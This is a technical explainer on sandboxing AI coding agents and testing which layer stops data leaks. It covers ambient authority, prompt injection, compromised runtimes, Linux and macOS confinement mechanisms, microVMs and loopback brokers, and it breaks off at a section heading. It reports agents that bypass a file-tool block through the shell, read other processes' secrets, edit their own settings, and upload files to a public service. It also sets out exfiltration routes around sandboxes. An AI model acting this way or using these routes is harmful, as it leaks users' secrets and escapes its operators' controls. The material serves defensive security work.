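# Sandboxing an AI agent's files, processes and network, and testing which layer stops data from leaking

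## How an agent leaks data, and where a sandbox can stop it

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out actions for it, called the agent runtime (or, in many papers, the harness). The model only turns text into more text. The runtime sends it a prompt and checks the reply for tool calls, such as opening a file, running a shell command or fetching a web page. If there is a call, the runtime performs it and puts the result into the next prompt. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI run this loop on a developer's own machine, where the developer's passwords and keys are also stored.

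The loop that lets an agent fix a bug also lets it exfiltrate data, which means sending private data to a recipient that the policy does not allow. A sandbox limits what the agent's processes can read, write, run or connect to. Something outside the agent, usually the operating system, enforces these limits. Most deployments combine a sandbox with other defences, and it is often unclear which of them stops a leak.

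### The authority an agent inherits

An operating system decides what a program may do largely based on which user started it. An agent started by a developer can therefore open any file the developer can open and use any login stored on the machine, whether or not the task requires it. This authority is called ambient because the program gets it from whoever launched it and uses it without specifying which permission it relies on. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reverses an old rule of computer protection, that programs have no access by default. Coding agents start with access to the user's files, credentials and network, and then read repository text and issue trackers that strangers can write to.

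*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this inheritance goes in the three coding agents named above, all running the same model. In all three, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, and those variables can include secrets such as API keys. When told to read out such a secret, Codex CLI complied in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five. Gemini CLI masked the value every time, but the model did the masking, and no runtime blocked the read. In all 45 runs with a sub-agent, which an agent starts to handle part of a job, the sub-agent could write outside the project directory exactly when its parent could.

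### Prompt injection and the compromised runtime

In a prompt injection, the attacker steers the model by writing text that the agent will read, and can do nothing else. In the threat model of *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the attacker can influence retrieved content and tool outputs, but not the system prompt, the code of the defences or the runtime process. The user's request is harmless, and so is the model on its own.

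A much stronger assumption is that the runtime is compromised, meaning the attacker controls the model and all code in the agent's process. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) designs for this case, "as if a prompt injection had succeeded completely". Commey also assumes that the attacker knows the policy and may plant files in the project before the session begins.

Which defences count depends on whether the attacker is using injected text or has compromised the runtime. Suppose the runtime shows an approval prompt before each web request. The prompt is an obstacle to injected text, provided every web request passes through it. But an attacker who has compromised the runtime controls the code that displays the prompt, so only a check in another process or in the operating system's kernel still works.

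The stronger assumption is plausible because an agent with a shell can run code that the injected text asked for. Li and colleagues found that each of the three agents could write its own settings file when its permission mode was set to bypass, though they did not show that the agent then adopted the change. There may also be no outside attacker. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) considers both a misaligned model and a prompt-injected one, and treats both as untrusted, along with any code the model submits. The motive makes no difference to the sandbox, because the same process makes the same request in either case.

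### The four links of a leak

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the conditions for a successful leak as a conjunction:

$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

Here $S$ is access to a secret, $T$ is the trigger that sets off the malicious behaviour, $A$ is the authority to propose or execute an action, $E$ is a permitted way out, and $R$ is an adversary who can receive or decode the result. Matsuoka studies dormant backdoors, where the trigger needs its own term. For sandboxing, $T$ and $A$ merge, and the chain has four links: a secret is readable, something acts to send it, a channel leads off the machine, and someone can receive it.

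A leak requires every link in the formula to hold, so breaking any one of them stops it. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine with no network cannot send data home on its own, even if its weights encode malicious intent. But the formula describes only one route. A real machine holds many secrets and has several ways out, and data can leak if all the links hold for any one combination of secret, channel and recipient. A control that blocks one route can therefore leave others open.

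Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent's workspace, which is the project directory, contains a .env file, where programmers commonly keep passwords for a program to load when it starts. This one holds a canary, a unique fake password whose appearance anywhere else proves a leak. The developer's home directory, outside the workspace, holds an SSH key, which logs the developer in to other machines. The agent may contact one approved web service. The runtime also sends whatever the agent reads into its prompt to the company that hosts the model, so the example counts that company as a permitted recipient. Nobody else outside the machine may receive either secret.

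*The Framing Gap* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which an agent summarising a web page holds a token that it may send only to one trusted host. The task doesn't require the token, so any outgoing call that contains it is an unambiguous sign of a leak. The paper also mentions a harder and more realistic case, a token that must go to host A but never to host B. Many real .env files contain secrets like this, such as a database password that has to be sent to the database. Using a canary makes leaks easier to measure but loses some of this realism.

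Four controls act on the chain. One is capability projection, which means giving an agent only the tools and data that its current task permits. Another is a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox that checks the agent's requests and carries out the permitted ones.

| Control | Link it can break | Effect in the example | Route it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement of files and processes by the operating system | Readable secret | The agent's processes cannot open the SSH key | The .env file, if the whole workspace is readable |
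| Restriction of network connections | Channel | A connection to an unknown server fails | The approved service, and any local program with wider network access |
| Capability projection | Readable secret, act of sending | The agent works on a copy of the project without .env, or has no tool for web requests | Whatever the task does need, and whatever a compromised runtime can reach without the tools |
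| Broker | Readable secret, channel, recipient | The broker holds a request for .env until a person approves it, and sends only to the approved service | A secret encoded in a permitted request |

The SSH key is the easier of the two secrets to protect. The agent does not need it to fix a test, so a rule that hides the home directory causes the developer little inconvenience. The canary is in .env, among the files the agent has to work on, and the test may load that file when it runs. Hiding .env can therefore break the task, but if it stays readable, only the later links can stop a leak.

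The approved web service poses a similar problem. If outsiders can read what the agent posts there, the agent can leak data to them through an address the policy allows. Commey treats attacks that encode data the agent is allowed to read into traffic to a permitted endpoint as out of scope. Commey's broker scans outgoing requests for known secret formats, but 2 of the 74 attacks in the evaluation still succeeded, both by encoding a secret into traffic to a permitted endpoint.

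Other defences target the act of sending, by training the model to ignore injected instructions or by filtering what it reads. These lower the odds of a leak, but Commey observes that adaptive attackers continue to get past them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly concludes that detection reduces the risk without eliminating it. It proposes setting an agent's authority through explicit constraints that hold even if the model has been misled. All four controls are meant to do this, and the theory behind them is much older than AI agents.

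### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the problem with ambient authority and illustrated it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the billing information was lost.

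The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, and could not specify which one to use when it opened a file. Patching the rules for opening files did not help much, because each new clause created a security hole or broke a legitimate program. The rule eventually needed fourteen boolean operators. Hardy's solution was the capability, a permission that both names a resource and grants its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would have its own for the statistics file. Knowing the billing file's name would not give access to it.

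An agent that reads a hostile web page and then opens .env with the developer's authority is in much the same position as the program in Hardy's case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences. First, the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Second, the authority passes through people, operators, runtimes, sub-agents and services. Third, the hostile request arrives as content inside a document or email, whereas Hardy's user made an explicit call.

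This dependence on the prompt makes Hardy's remedy less effective. The compiler's code always distinguished statistics from debugging output and only lacked a way to pass that distinction to the operating system. A model has no reliable record of whose request it is carrying out. If it holds one capability to read .env and another to post to the approved service, injected text can still induce it to use them together. The main benefit of capabilities for an agent is therefore probably that they can be withheld, which is the argument for capability projection.

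*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, only for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. An example is an employee asking an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. The .env leak would not qualify, because the developer is allowed to read that file. Li and colleagues apply the term to prompt injection generally, which includes the .env leak.

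### Confinement

Access control determines who may read a file. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers what happens after the file is read. It describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else, and wants to be certain that the program cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Unlike wrong output, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

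Total isolation, the rule that a confined program calls no other program, is sufficient to prevent leaks. Lampson thought it quite impractical, and an agent with a hosted model cannot follow it because its prompts have to leave the machine. A weaker rule, transitivity, requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined too. For an agent, this covers every command it starts and every local service that will do work at its request. Sandboxing only the runtime achieves little if the runtime can use an unconfined process to make the connection.

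Lampson sorted the ways data can leak into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. In the example, the agent could leave the canary in a file that an unconfined program later reads (storage), work it into an ordinary request to the approved service (a legitimate channel), or signal it by varying the load it puts on the machine (a covert channel). Lampson considered storage fairly easy to block once the designer has identified every kind of it, though identifying them all is the hard part. He suggested limiting how much data covert channels can carry, as an easier alternative to closing them. Commey leaves covert channels out of scope. That seems reasonable while plainer routes remain open, but it means "confined" has a weaker sense here than Lampson gave it.

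### The reference monitor

Some mechanism has to enforce the boundary. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes this mechanism as a reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised ones. Anderson required that it always be invoked, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse.

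Li and colleagues apply the same test to agent defences. A rule in the system prompt fails every requirement because the model might not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify its effect. A check inside a single tool does better, but the agent can bypass it by using another tool. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, but in all five runs with a live model, the agent wrote the file through its shell. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

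They grade host sandboxes as meeting all three requirements, which looks generous given how much code the sandboxes depend on. They use "verifiable" to mean that someone can check the policy in advance, but Anderson was asking whether the mechanism could be checked, and a modern general-purpose kernel is far larger than the system he rejected. Commey's broker, with 3,164 lines of trusted code excluding tests and dependencies, is closer to Anderson's original idea, though it also relies on the kernel underneath.

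### Why a blocked attack is hard to attribute

If the canary never reaches the attacker, the file rule, the network rule or the broker may have stopped it, or the model may never have tried to send it. In all five of Li and colleagues' runs, Claude Code's model made no attempt to contact a forbidden internal host, although a scripted shell command got through. If two layers would each have stopped the attack, it still fails when either one is missing, so only repeating the attack with a layer removed can show whether that layer was needed.

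## How the operating system confines an agent's processes and files

Operating-system confinement protects the SSH key in the running example better than it protects .env. Most of the evidence for this kind of confinement comes from design papers and documentation that explain why a sandbox should work, and only a little comes from tests.

### The guarantee as a specification

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, write the guarantee down compactly. They train a language model to solve tasks by writing shell commands, and they run each command in a sandbox. Let $P$ be the process that runs the command together with all its descendants, $W$ the working directory for the task, and $\mathcal{P}_{ro}$ a fixed list of system paths. The sandbox should ensure that

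$$\text{writes}(P) \subseteq W, \quad \text{reads}(P) \subseteq W \cup \mathcal{P}_{ro}, \quad \text{net}(P) = \emptyset, \quad \text{wall}(P) \le T_{\text{wall}}$$

The command writes only inside the workspace, reads only from the workspace and the listed paths, opens no network connections, and stops by a deadline, which was 10 seconds in the experiments.

In the running example, $W$ is the project directory and the listed paths hold the shell, the programming language and its libraries. The SSH key is outside both, so the sandbox must block any attempt to read it. The .env file is in $W$, so a command that prints the canary meets the specification.

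The network clause is stricter than the example needs, since the agent is allowed to contact one approved web service. It also applies only to the command, not to the rest of the agent. The sandbox returns the command's output to the program that started it. In a coding agent, that program is the runtime, which has a network connection. A canary that can't leave the sandbox over the network can still reach the runtime in ordinary output and leak through the runtime's connection.

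NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires restricting outgoing network connections, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. It only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. An installation with just the mandatory controls would leave the SSH key readable and depend on the network rule alone to keep it on the machine. Under Su and Wen's specification, the file rule and the network rule would each stop that leak.

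### What the kernel checks, and when

To read a disk or open a connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes change how the kernel handles these requests, and Linux offers three main ways to do this.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the file tree, the network interfaces or the table of running processes. The kernel sets up this private version when a process starts or requests it, and then uses it to look up every path, address or process number. If the private file tree omits the home directory, the path to the SSH key does not exist for those processes. A private process table would also fix a weakness that Li and colleagues found in three coding agents, where one process could read another's environment variables. Su and Wen use a network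 namespace, which starts without any route off the machine, and a user namespace, which lets them create the network namespace without administrator rights.

Landlock leaves the file tree as it is and restricts what a process may do with it. Salaün (2026) states in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation for the feature, that its goal is to restrict the ambient rights of a set of processes, which are the rights a coding agent inherits. The process builds a list of rules, each pairing a path with the actions permitted there, and then applies the list to itself. In Su and Wen's sandbox, the rules for system paths permit reading, listing and executing, and the rule for the workspace adds writing, creating and removing. The kernel checks the rules when the process opens a file. A file that was already open when the rules took effect stays usable, so the program that launches the sandbox must not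 hand over open files it wants to protect. Once the rules are in effect, the process can only add more restrictions, according to a copy of the documentation kept by AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution.

The third mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls. At the start of each call, the kernel runs a small program that receives the call's number and arguments as plain numbers. A file path appears only as a memory address, which the filter cannot follow. The filter can therefore forbid a whole kind of call, but it cannot let the agent open a source file while forbidding it to open the SSH key. Its main use is to block access to kernel features the agent doesn't need, which also reduces the amount of kernel code that hostile commands can reach.

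A seccomp filter can also pause a call and pass it to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the value the address points to. If the supervisor checks the value and then lets the kernel continue, another thread can change the value before the kernel reads it again. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox whose supervisor avoids this race for network connections by copying the destination once, checking the copy, and using it to make the connection itself.

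The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. A profile lists the operations that a process may perform and those it is explicitly forbidden to perform, and the kernel checks each operation against the profile when the process attempts it. Like Landlock, Seatbelt can restrict access by file path.

### Which processes the restrictions cover

Running one test can start a shell, a test runner, a build tool and several helper programs. A check inside the runtime can inspect the first command but, as NVIDIA points out, cannot control what that command starts. Child processes inherit kernel restrictions from their parents, so the restrictions cover all of these programs. The manual page *landlock(7)* defines Landlock as letting processes restrict "themselves and their future children", and child processes also inherit namespaces, seccomp filters and Seatbelt profiles.

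*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) describes several attempts to get around this inheritance using sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, from inside a Landlock sandbox. In one attempt, the researchers had placed a copy of sudo in a permitted directory before the sandbox started. Every attempt failed, partly because of Landlock and partly because the container had the no-new-privileges flag, which stops programs from gaining rights when they start. A few manual attempts are weak evidence of security, but the results agree with the documentation. The researchers also note that Landlock did not cover UDP, one of the two main ways of sending data over a network, so UDP traffic needs another control.

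Inheritance only helps if the restrictions are in place before any untrusted code runs. Su and Wen's launcher first starts a child process in the new namespaces. The child sets the no-new-privileges flag, checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports, installs the rules and moves to the workspace before it starts a shell with the model's command. The parent stays outside with a timer. When time runs out, it sends a signal to end the child's session, which is a group of related processes. The time limit looks weaker than the other three clauses, because a Linux process can start its own session, which the signal would not reach. A private process table would prevent this escape, since the kernel ends every process in the table when the first one ends.

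The restrictions do not apply to processes that the agent did not start, such as a database or editor already running on the machine, and often they do not apply to the agent runtime either. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes Claude Code's sandbox as covering the shell commands it wraps and their child processes. Sandlock can work this way too, and Wang and Zheng say that they trust the runtime.

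That arrangement is a suitable defense against an attacker who can only inject text and whose plan depends on shell commands. An attacker who has compromised the runtime can read the SSH key from the runtime's own process without starting a command. In Sandlock's second mode, the runtime applies Landlock rules to itself after it has started, giving up access it no longer needs. The other solution is to put the whole agent inside the boundary, which is how people generally use gVisor and microVMs.

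### Shared and separate kernels

Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt all leave the agent's programs running on the host's kernel. A program that can reach a flaw in that kernel may be able to switch off every restriction at once. This is Anderson's old objection to relying on an operating system too large to analyse, and Wang and Zheng accept it and exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. They recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

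A microVM is a virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. The agent's system calls go to that guest kernel, and the host receives only requests for virtual devices such as a disk or network card. To reach the host, an attacker has to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that provides those devices. gVisor is an intermediate option, a program that reimplements much of Linux and handles the agent's system calls itself, so the agent's code does not call the host's kernel directly.

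| Mechanism | Effect on the SSH key in the example | Child processes | Kernel that answers the agent's system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Its path leads nowhere if the private file tree omits the home directory | Start in the same namespaces | The host's |
| seccomp | None by itself, because the filter cannot judge paths | Keep the filter | The host's |
| Landlock | Opening it fails unless a rule permits it | Keep the rules | The host's |
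| Seatbelt | Opening it fails if the profile forbids it | Keep the profile | The host's |
| gVisor | It is absent unless the operator shares the home directory | Run in the same sandbox | gVisor, running as a program on the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | It is absent unless the operator shares the home directory | Run in the same virtual machine | A separate guest kernel |

How much isolation the separate kernel adds depends on what it is compared with. In *SideKernel*, a paper on a microVM sandbox for macOS, Prasakis (2026) takes it as established that containers isolate less well than microVMs. A container is a packaged program that runs in its own namespaces on the host's kernel. Prasakis considers it an open question whether microVMs isolate better than Seatbelt, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy inside it.

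A separate kernel also doesn't stop leaks that require no escape from the sandbox. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran an agent inside gVisor with network access and asked it for a screenshot of a website. The agent's web interface could not show the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with a link. The picture was harmless and nobody had attacked the agent, but the same steps would have published a private file. gVisor had worked as designed, but Perot and Chen, writing on the gVisor project's own site, call it "necessary, but not sufficient" because somebody still has to decide what the sandboxed agent may reach.

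### Sandlock's checks and its running costs

Developers are more likely to leave a sandbox on if it is fast, and coding agents run many short commands. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for this kind of work, and it needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules that can be set in advance, such as which directories are readable, through Landlock and seccomp. Only decisions that depend on what happens during the run go to the slower supervisor. If neither layer can enforce a rule without a race condition, Sandlock blocks the operation. It also does not start on a kernel whose Landlock version is too old, where some other tools might apply a weaker policy without warning.

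They tested whether the rules take effect with ten checks:

- Four checks covered reading and writing. Access outside the permitted paths failed, and access inside them worked.
- Two covered connections, one to a permitted address and one to an address off the list.
- Two ran a pair of linked commands with different permissions. The command with access to a private directory could read it, and its neighbour could not.
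- Two covered resource limits. Starting too many processes produced an error, and asking for too much memory ended the process.

All ten checks gave the result the policy required. Half of the checks on files and connections confirm that permitted actions still work, since a sandbox that blocked everything would pass the others. But each check is a fixed case that the developers chose, and none is an attempt to get around the rules. The checks show that Sandlock applies its policy in ordinary use, but not how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

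In a test using a command that only prints text, Sandlock added about 5 ms of start-up time, for a total of about 6 ms. Docker, the most widely used container system, took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. An agent that runs 50 commands a minute would spend about 13 seconds of that minute waiting with Docker and about a third of a second with Sandlock. This comparison assumes a new container for every command. A developer who keeps one container open for the whole session avoids most of Docker's delay after the first start, but each command can then see what earlier ones left behind.

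The paper also gives approximate start-up times of 30 ms for two lightweight namespace tools, 100 ms for the microVM system Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor. Its experiments cover only Sandlock, Docker and an unconfined run, so these figures are best read as rough guides. Perot and Chen describe gVisor sandboxes as starting and stopping "in milliseconds", which is hard to reconcile with 200 ms unless they meant a different set-up.

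Once a program is running, Sandlock slows it very little. Redis handled requests at about the same rate inside Sandlock as outside it, and at about 76% of that rate in Docker. Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified after Wang and Zheng granted access to the temporary directories these tools use. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study of compatibility to future work, though a broken tool is probably more likely than a few milliseconds of delay to make a developer switch off a sandbox.

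### How usable a microVM is

Prasakis studied that reason in an informal survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 ran them in a sandbox at the time and 35 never had. Most of the 35 had never considered it. People who had used a sandbox complained most about having to set up their tools again, getting network ports to work, and sharing files with the host. Prasakis recruited respondents largely through professional contacts, a third of them in security, and expects real adoption to be lower.

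SideKernel, the sandbox he built in response, runs the whole agent in a microVM. It automatically shares the developer's current directory with the virtual machine in both directions. A small proxy on the host adds the model provider credential to outgoing requests, so the credential stays outside the virtual machine except briefly during the first login.

Prasakis then compared five microVM sandboxes on 23 tests, nine on file sharing, five on networking and nine on setting up the environment. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a product from the company behind Docker, each passed 19 tests, and the other three each passed 12.

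SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored equally, but SideKernel's failures matter more for leaks. Three of the four tests it failed concern exfiltration: it had no log of the sites the agent contacted, no way to allow chosen addresses while blocking the rest, and no store for secrets other than the Claude login. Docker Sandboxes passed all three, and its failures concerned conveniences such as copying images to and from the clipboard. In the running example, a SideKernel user would have to either cut the agent off from the approved web service or give it access to the whole internet.

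Prasakis compared only microVMs, so these results do not show whether a microVM is easier or harder to use than a process sandbox such as Sandlock or Seatbelt. He also developed SideKernel and was the only tester, a bias he acknowledges and tried to limit by setting the pass criteria beforehand. The tests do not measure security. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and the case for its safety rests on the general design of microVMs.

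### A secret inside the workspace

A sandbox that shares the whole project directory exposes .env to the agent, whichever kernel the sandbox uses. Prasakis lists among SideKernel's accepted risks that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the shared directory.

One remedy is to make the file unreadable inside an otherwise readable directory. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* explains that a user of Claude Code's sandbox can allow reading throughout the home directory but deny it for every file named .env, and the denial overrides the wider permission. Several levels of settings can add denials, and no level can remove another's, so a company can set a rule that individual developers cannot undo. The sandbox can also unset listed environment variables before each command, which keeps commands from inheriting the password if the developer loaded .env into the shell before starting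 the agent.

The sandbox wraps shell commands, so a file-reading tool that runs inside the runtime needs its own rule. A rule about a file name also doesn't protect the same contents elsewhere, and a password in that file may also be in a log, a backup or the project's version history.

Blocking access to .env also breaks any test that loads it. If the test only needs some password to be present, a fake one will do. If it needs the real one, NVIDIA recommends secret injection, where a program outside the sandbox supplies the secret when it is needed. SideKernel's proxy does this for one credential, which works because the proxy can add the credential to a web request passing through it. A password is harder to keep out of the sandbox when the test's own code has to handle it.

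Sandlock suggests another approach, splitting the work into stages with different permissions. The test could run in a stage that can read .env but has no network, while the agent works in a stage that has network access but cannot read .env. However, the agent needs the test's output, and since the agent can edit the test, it can make the test print the password. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can do but does not check the content passing between stages. The split would protect the canary only if something limited the test's output, for instance to the names of the tests that passed and failed.

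### One file in a permitted directory

Some mechanisms cannot express Claude Code's exception for .env. Landlock's rules only grant access, and a rule for a directory applies to everything beneath it. If the workspace is readable, a second rule giving fewer rights to .env has no effect, because the kernel adds up the rights granted along the path. A second set of rules applied on top can narrow access further, but it also consists only of grants. This holds for version 6 of the Landlock interface, the oldest that Sandlock accepts. Landlock is still gaining features, so anyone relying on it should check the version on their machine.

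AlmaLinux's copy of the documentation advises granting rights as close to the leaves of the file tree as possible. A workable remedy is therefore for the launcher to list the project directory's contents and permit each item except .env, instead of permitting the whole directory. However, the list goes out of date. A new file added next to .env during the session has no rule of its own, so the agent may be unable to read it. A developer who tires of this will probably go back to permitting the whole directory.

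A second mechanism may be simpler for the exception. A mount namespace can place an empty file over .env, so programs in the sandbox read the empty file instead. A Seatbelt profile can deny access to the file directly. The developer can also move the secret outside the project and configure the program to read it from there. An ordinary workspace rule then protects the secret just as it protects the SSH key.

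### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

The specification covers what the agent's processes do during the session, but not what happens later to the files they leave behind. Suppose injected text causes the agent to write a configuration file in the project, and the developer's editor later runs a command named in that file. The editor runs outside the sandbox with all of the developer's authority, so the command can read the SSH key and send it to any server. The key can leak this way without any process in $P$ reading it, and so without the sandbox breaking any of its guarantees.

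Agent tools create many such opportunities because they support hooks, which are commands that run automatically on certain events, and start local tool servers with commands taken from settings files. NVIDIA warns that both often run outside the sandbox. It recommends blocking the agent from writing any file that configures them, including those inside the workspace, even with the user's approval. Only the user may change these files, by editing them directly. This also protects other people, since a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

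As with .env, the rule is hard to enforce because the protected files are inside a directory that is otherwise writable. With Landlock alone, the launcher again has to list each permitted item.

An agent blocked from changing configuration files must still be able to write ordinary code. It can put a harmful command in a test or build script, which the developer may then run in a normal terminal outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's recommended controls partly address this by putting the whole development environment, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. If the developer also runs and tests the project there, the harmful code can do no more than the agent could.

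Sandlock allows an earlier check, because it can hold back all of a command's file changes and show them to the user before applying or discarding them. This works only as well as the user's review, and one harmful line is easy to miss in a long list of changes from a legitimate task. SideKernel has no such review step for the project, because changes in the shared directory reach the host immediately. It also lets users save a customised system for later sessions, which would preserve anything harmful that an agent had installed in it. NVIDIA advises managing the life of a sandbox so that code and secrets do not build up inside, which in practice means regularly starting from a clean copy.

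## Network connections, and why loopback is a weaker boundary

An agent that can read .env can send the canary out over any connection its sandbox permits. A common design cuts the sandbox off from the internet and leaves it one local connection to a broker, which makes the approved requests. Some forms of that local connection let the agent reach far more than the broker.

### Seven transport profiles

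A transport profile is the set of connections a sandboxed process can open and the endpoints they reach. Many profiles use loopback, the network interface that programs on one machine use to communicate with each other, usually at the address 127.0.0.1. A program that accepts connections there listens on a numbered port. A Unix-domain socket also connects programs on one machine, but it usually has a file path instead of an address and port. A virtual-machine socket, or vsock, connects a virtual machine to programs outside it without a network card.

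| Profile | Who can connect to the other end | How the other end identifies the caller | What else the agent can reach | Whether names resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nobody | No caller to identify | Local services with a visible Unix-domain socket, unless the sandbox blocks those too | No, unless a local resolver has such a socket |
| One Unix-domain socket to a broker | Processes that can see the path and have permission to use it | The kernel reports the caller's user and process | Whatever the broker agrees to do | Only through the broker |
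| One vsock connection | Programs in the connected virtual machine | By virtual machine, not by program | Other services that accept vsock connections, if the rule is loose | Only through the program at the other end |
| One exact loopback port | Any program on the machine that no rule stops | Not at all, without a token or a separate port for each agent | Whatever program is listening on that port | Only through the broker |
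| All of loopback | Any program on the machine that no rule stops | Not at all, without a token | Every local service that listens there | Often, through a local resolver |
| Host allowlist | Usually anyone on the internet | By login, if the service requires one | Everything else the approved hosts serve | Usually |
| Proxy settings the agent can unset | Anyone | Not at all | The whole internet and all of loopback | Yes |

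The proxy settings in the last row are usually environment variables that hold a proxy's address. Most programs read them and send their web requests to the proxy, but a program can ignore them, so the settings only help if another rule blocks every route around the proxy.

Removing network access entirely is effective against leaks, but it also blocks legitimate work. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, ran 80 scripted attacks against a sandbox built like the ones in Claude Code and Codex CLI. With the network on, 68 attacks succeeded, and with it off, 48 did. The 20 that stopped working were exactly the ones that sent secrets out. But without the network, the agent could no longer install packages, call web services or, in the running example, use the approved service.

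A sandbox set to "no network" can still leak data through local sockets. On Linux, a private network namespace hides the machine's network interfaces, but programs find named Unix-domain sockets through the file tree. If the socket of a local service with internet access is visible inside the sandbox, a program there may be able to send data out through that service.

### An address and port do not identify the caller

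When a program connects to a broker on loopback, the broker receives the caller's address, also 127.0.0.1, and a temporary port number. Neither identifies whether the caller is the intended agent, another agent, another user's program or a web browser. The broker can look up the port number in the operating system's connection table to find the process, but by then that process may have exited or passed the connection to another process.

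With a Unix-domain socket, the kernel reports which user and process opened the connection, and an ordinary caller cannot forge this. File permissions limit who may connect, and a sandbox with a private file tree can leave the socket out. A Unix-domain socket is closer to Hardy's capabilities than a loopback port is, because somebody has to give a process access to the socket, whereas any program can guess a port number.

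A broker on loopback can require a token, a long random string that only the right agent should have. The protection depends on where the agent keeps the token. If it is in an environment variable, other agents run by the same user could read it, unless each agent has a private process table.

The agent also can't be sure which program it is talking to, because its sandbox rule allows connections to a port regardless of which program is listening there. If the broker crashes and another program takes the port, the agent's requests go to that program. A Unix socket has this weakness only if other programs can write to the directory that contains it.

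A caller that the broker misidentifies benefits from the mistake if the broker adds credentials to requests or gives one agent wider access than another. The caller has little to gain on a machine with a single agent and a broker that treats every caller alike.

### Local services with wider access than the agent

Developers often allow all loopback connections because their tools need them. For example, a test may start a web server and connect to it. But the same rule also lets the agent connect to every other service listening on loopback, such as databases, debugging ports and package caches. Many of these don't require a login, on the assumption that only trusted local programs can reach them.

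Some local services can also reach the internet. Suppose the developer runs a package cache that fetches files from any address a caller gives it. The agent cannot connect to an unknown server itself, but it can ask the cache to connect, with the canary in the request. No sandbox rule fails, but the arrangement breaks Lampson's transitivity rule because the cache is unconfined.

This problem arises when the sandbox shares the host's loopback interface. Linux gives each private network namespace its own loopback interface, which reaches only services started inside that namespace. A test can still start its web server and connect to it, but it can't reach the host's package cache. Some tools that connect a namespace to the outside can forward its loopback ports to the host's, which exposes the host's services again, so their settings are worth checking. macOS has no network namespaces, so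 a sandbox there has to list the ports it permits.

A broker needs its own rule about loopback, because 127.0.0.1 always refers to the machine or namespace of the program that opens the connection. If an agent asks the broker to fetch a page from 127.0.0.1, the broker becomes a confused deputy, connecting to a service on its own side that the agent could not have reached. OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for isolating agents, therefore refuses loopback destinations outright. It also refuses link-local addresses, including the range from which cloud machines commonly fetch their credentials. An operator can still permit other private ranges.

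### Which connections Landlock covers

Landlock cannot restrict a port to loopback, because its TCP rules specify a port but no address. A rule that lets the agent reach a broker on port 8080 of its own machine also lets it reach port 8080 on any other machine, including one where an attacker has chosen to listen on that port. Similarly, allowing port 443 for the approved web service allows encrypted web traffic to the whole internet.

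Wang and Zheng report that Landlock's interface gained rules for files in version 1, TCP ports in version 4, and abstract Unix-domain sockets, which have no file path, in version 6. They also report that Landlock does not cover UDP or ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command. DNS lookups, which turn names into addresses, usually travel over UDP, so a policy made only of Landlock's TCP rules does not block them.

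Landlock rules for named Unix-domain sockets came later still. Sakkinen, in a post about a sandbox tool called Landstrip, describes them as an upcoming feature of Linux 7.1. Landstrip uses seccomp on kernels without the feature. A plain seccomp filter is cruder because it cannot read the socket's path, so it cannot tell the broker's socket from any other. On older kernels, a Landlock policy that hides the files in a directory does not by itself stop a process from connecting to a socket there.

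### When a Unix-domain socket is no safer

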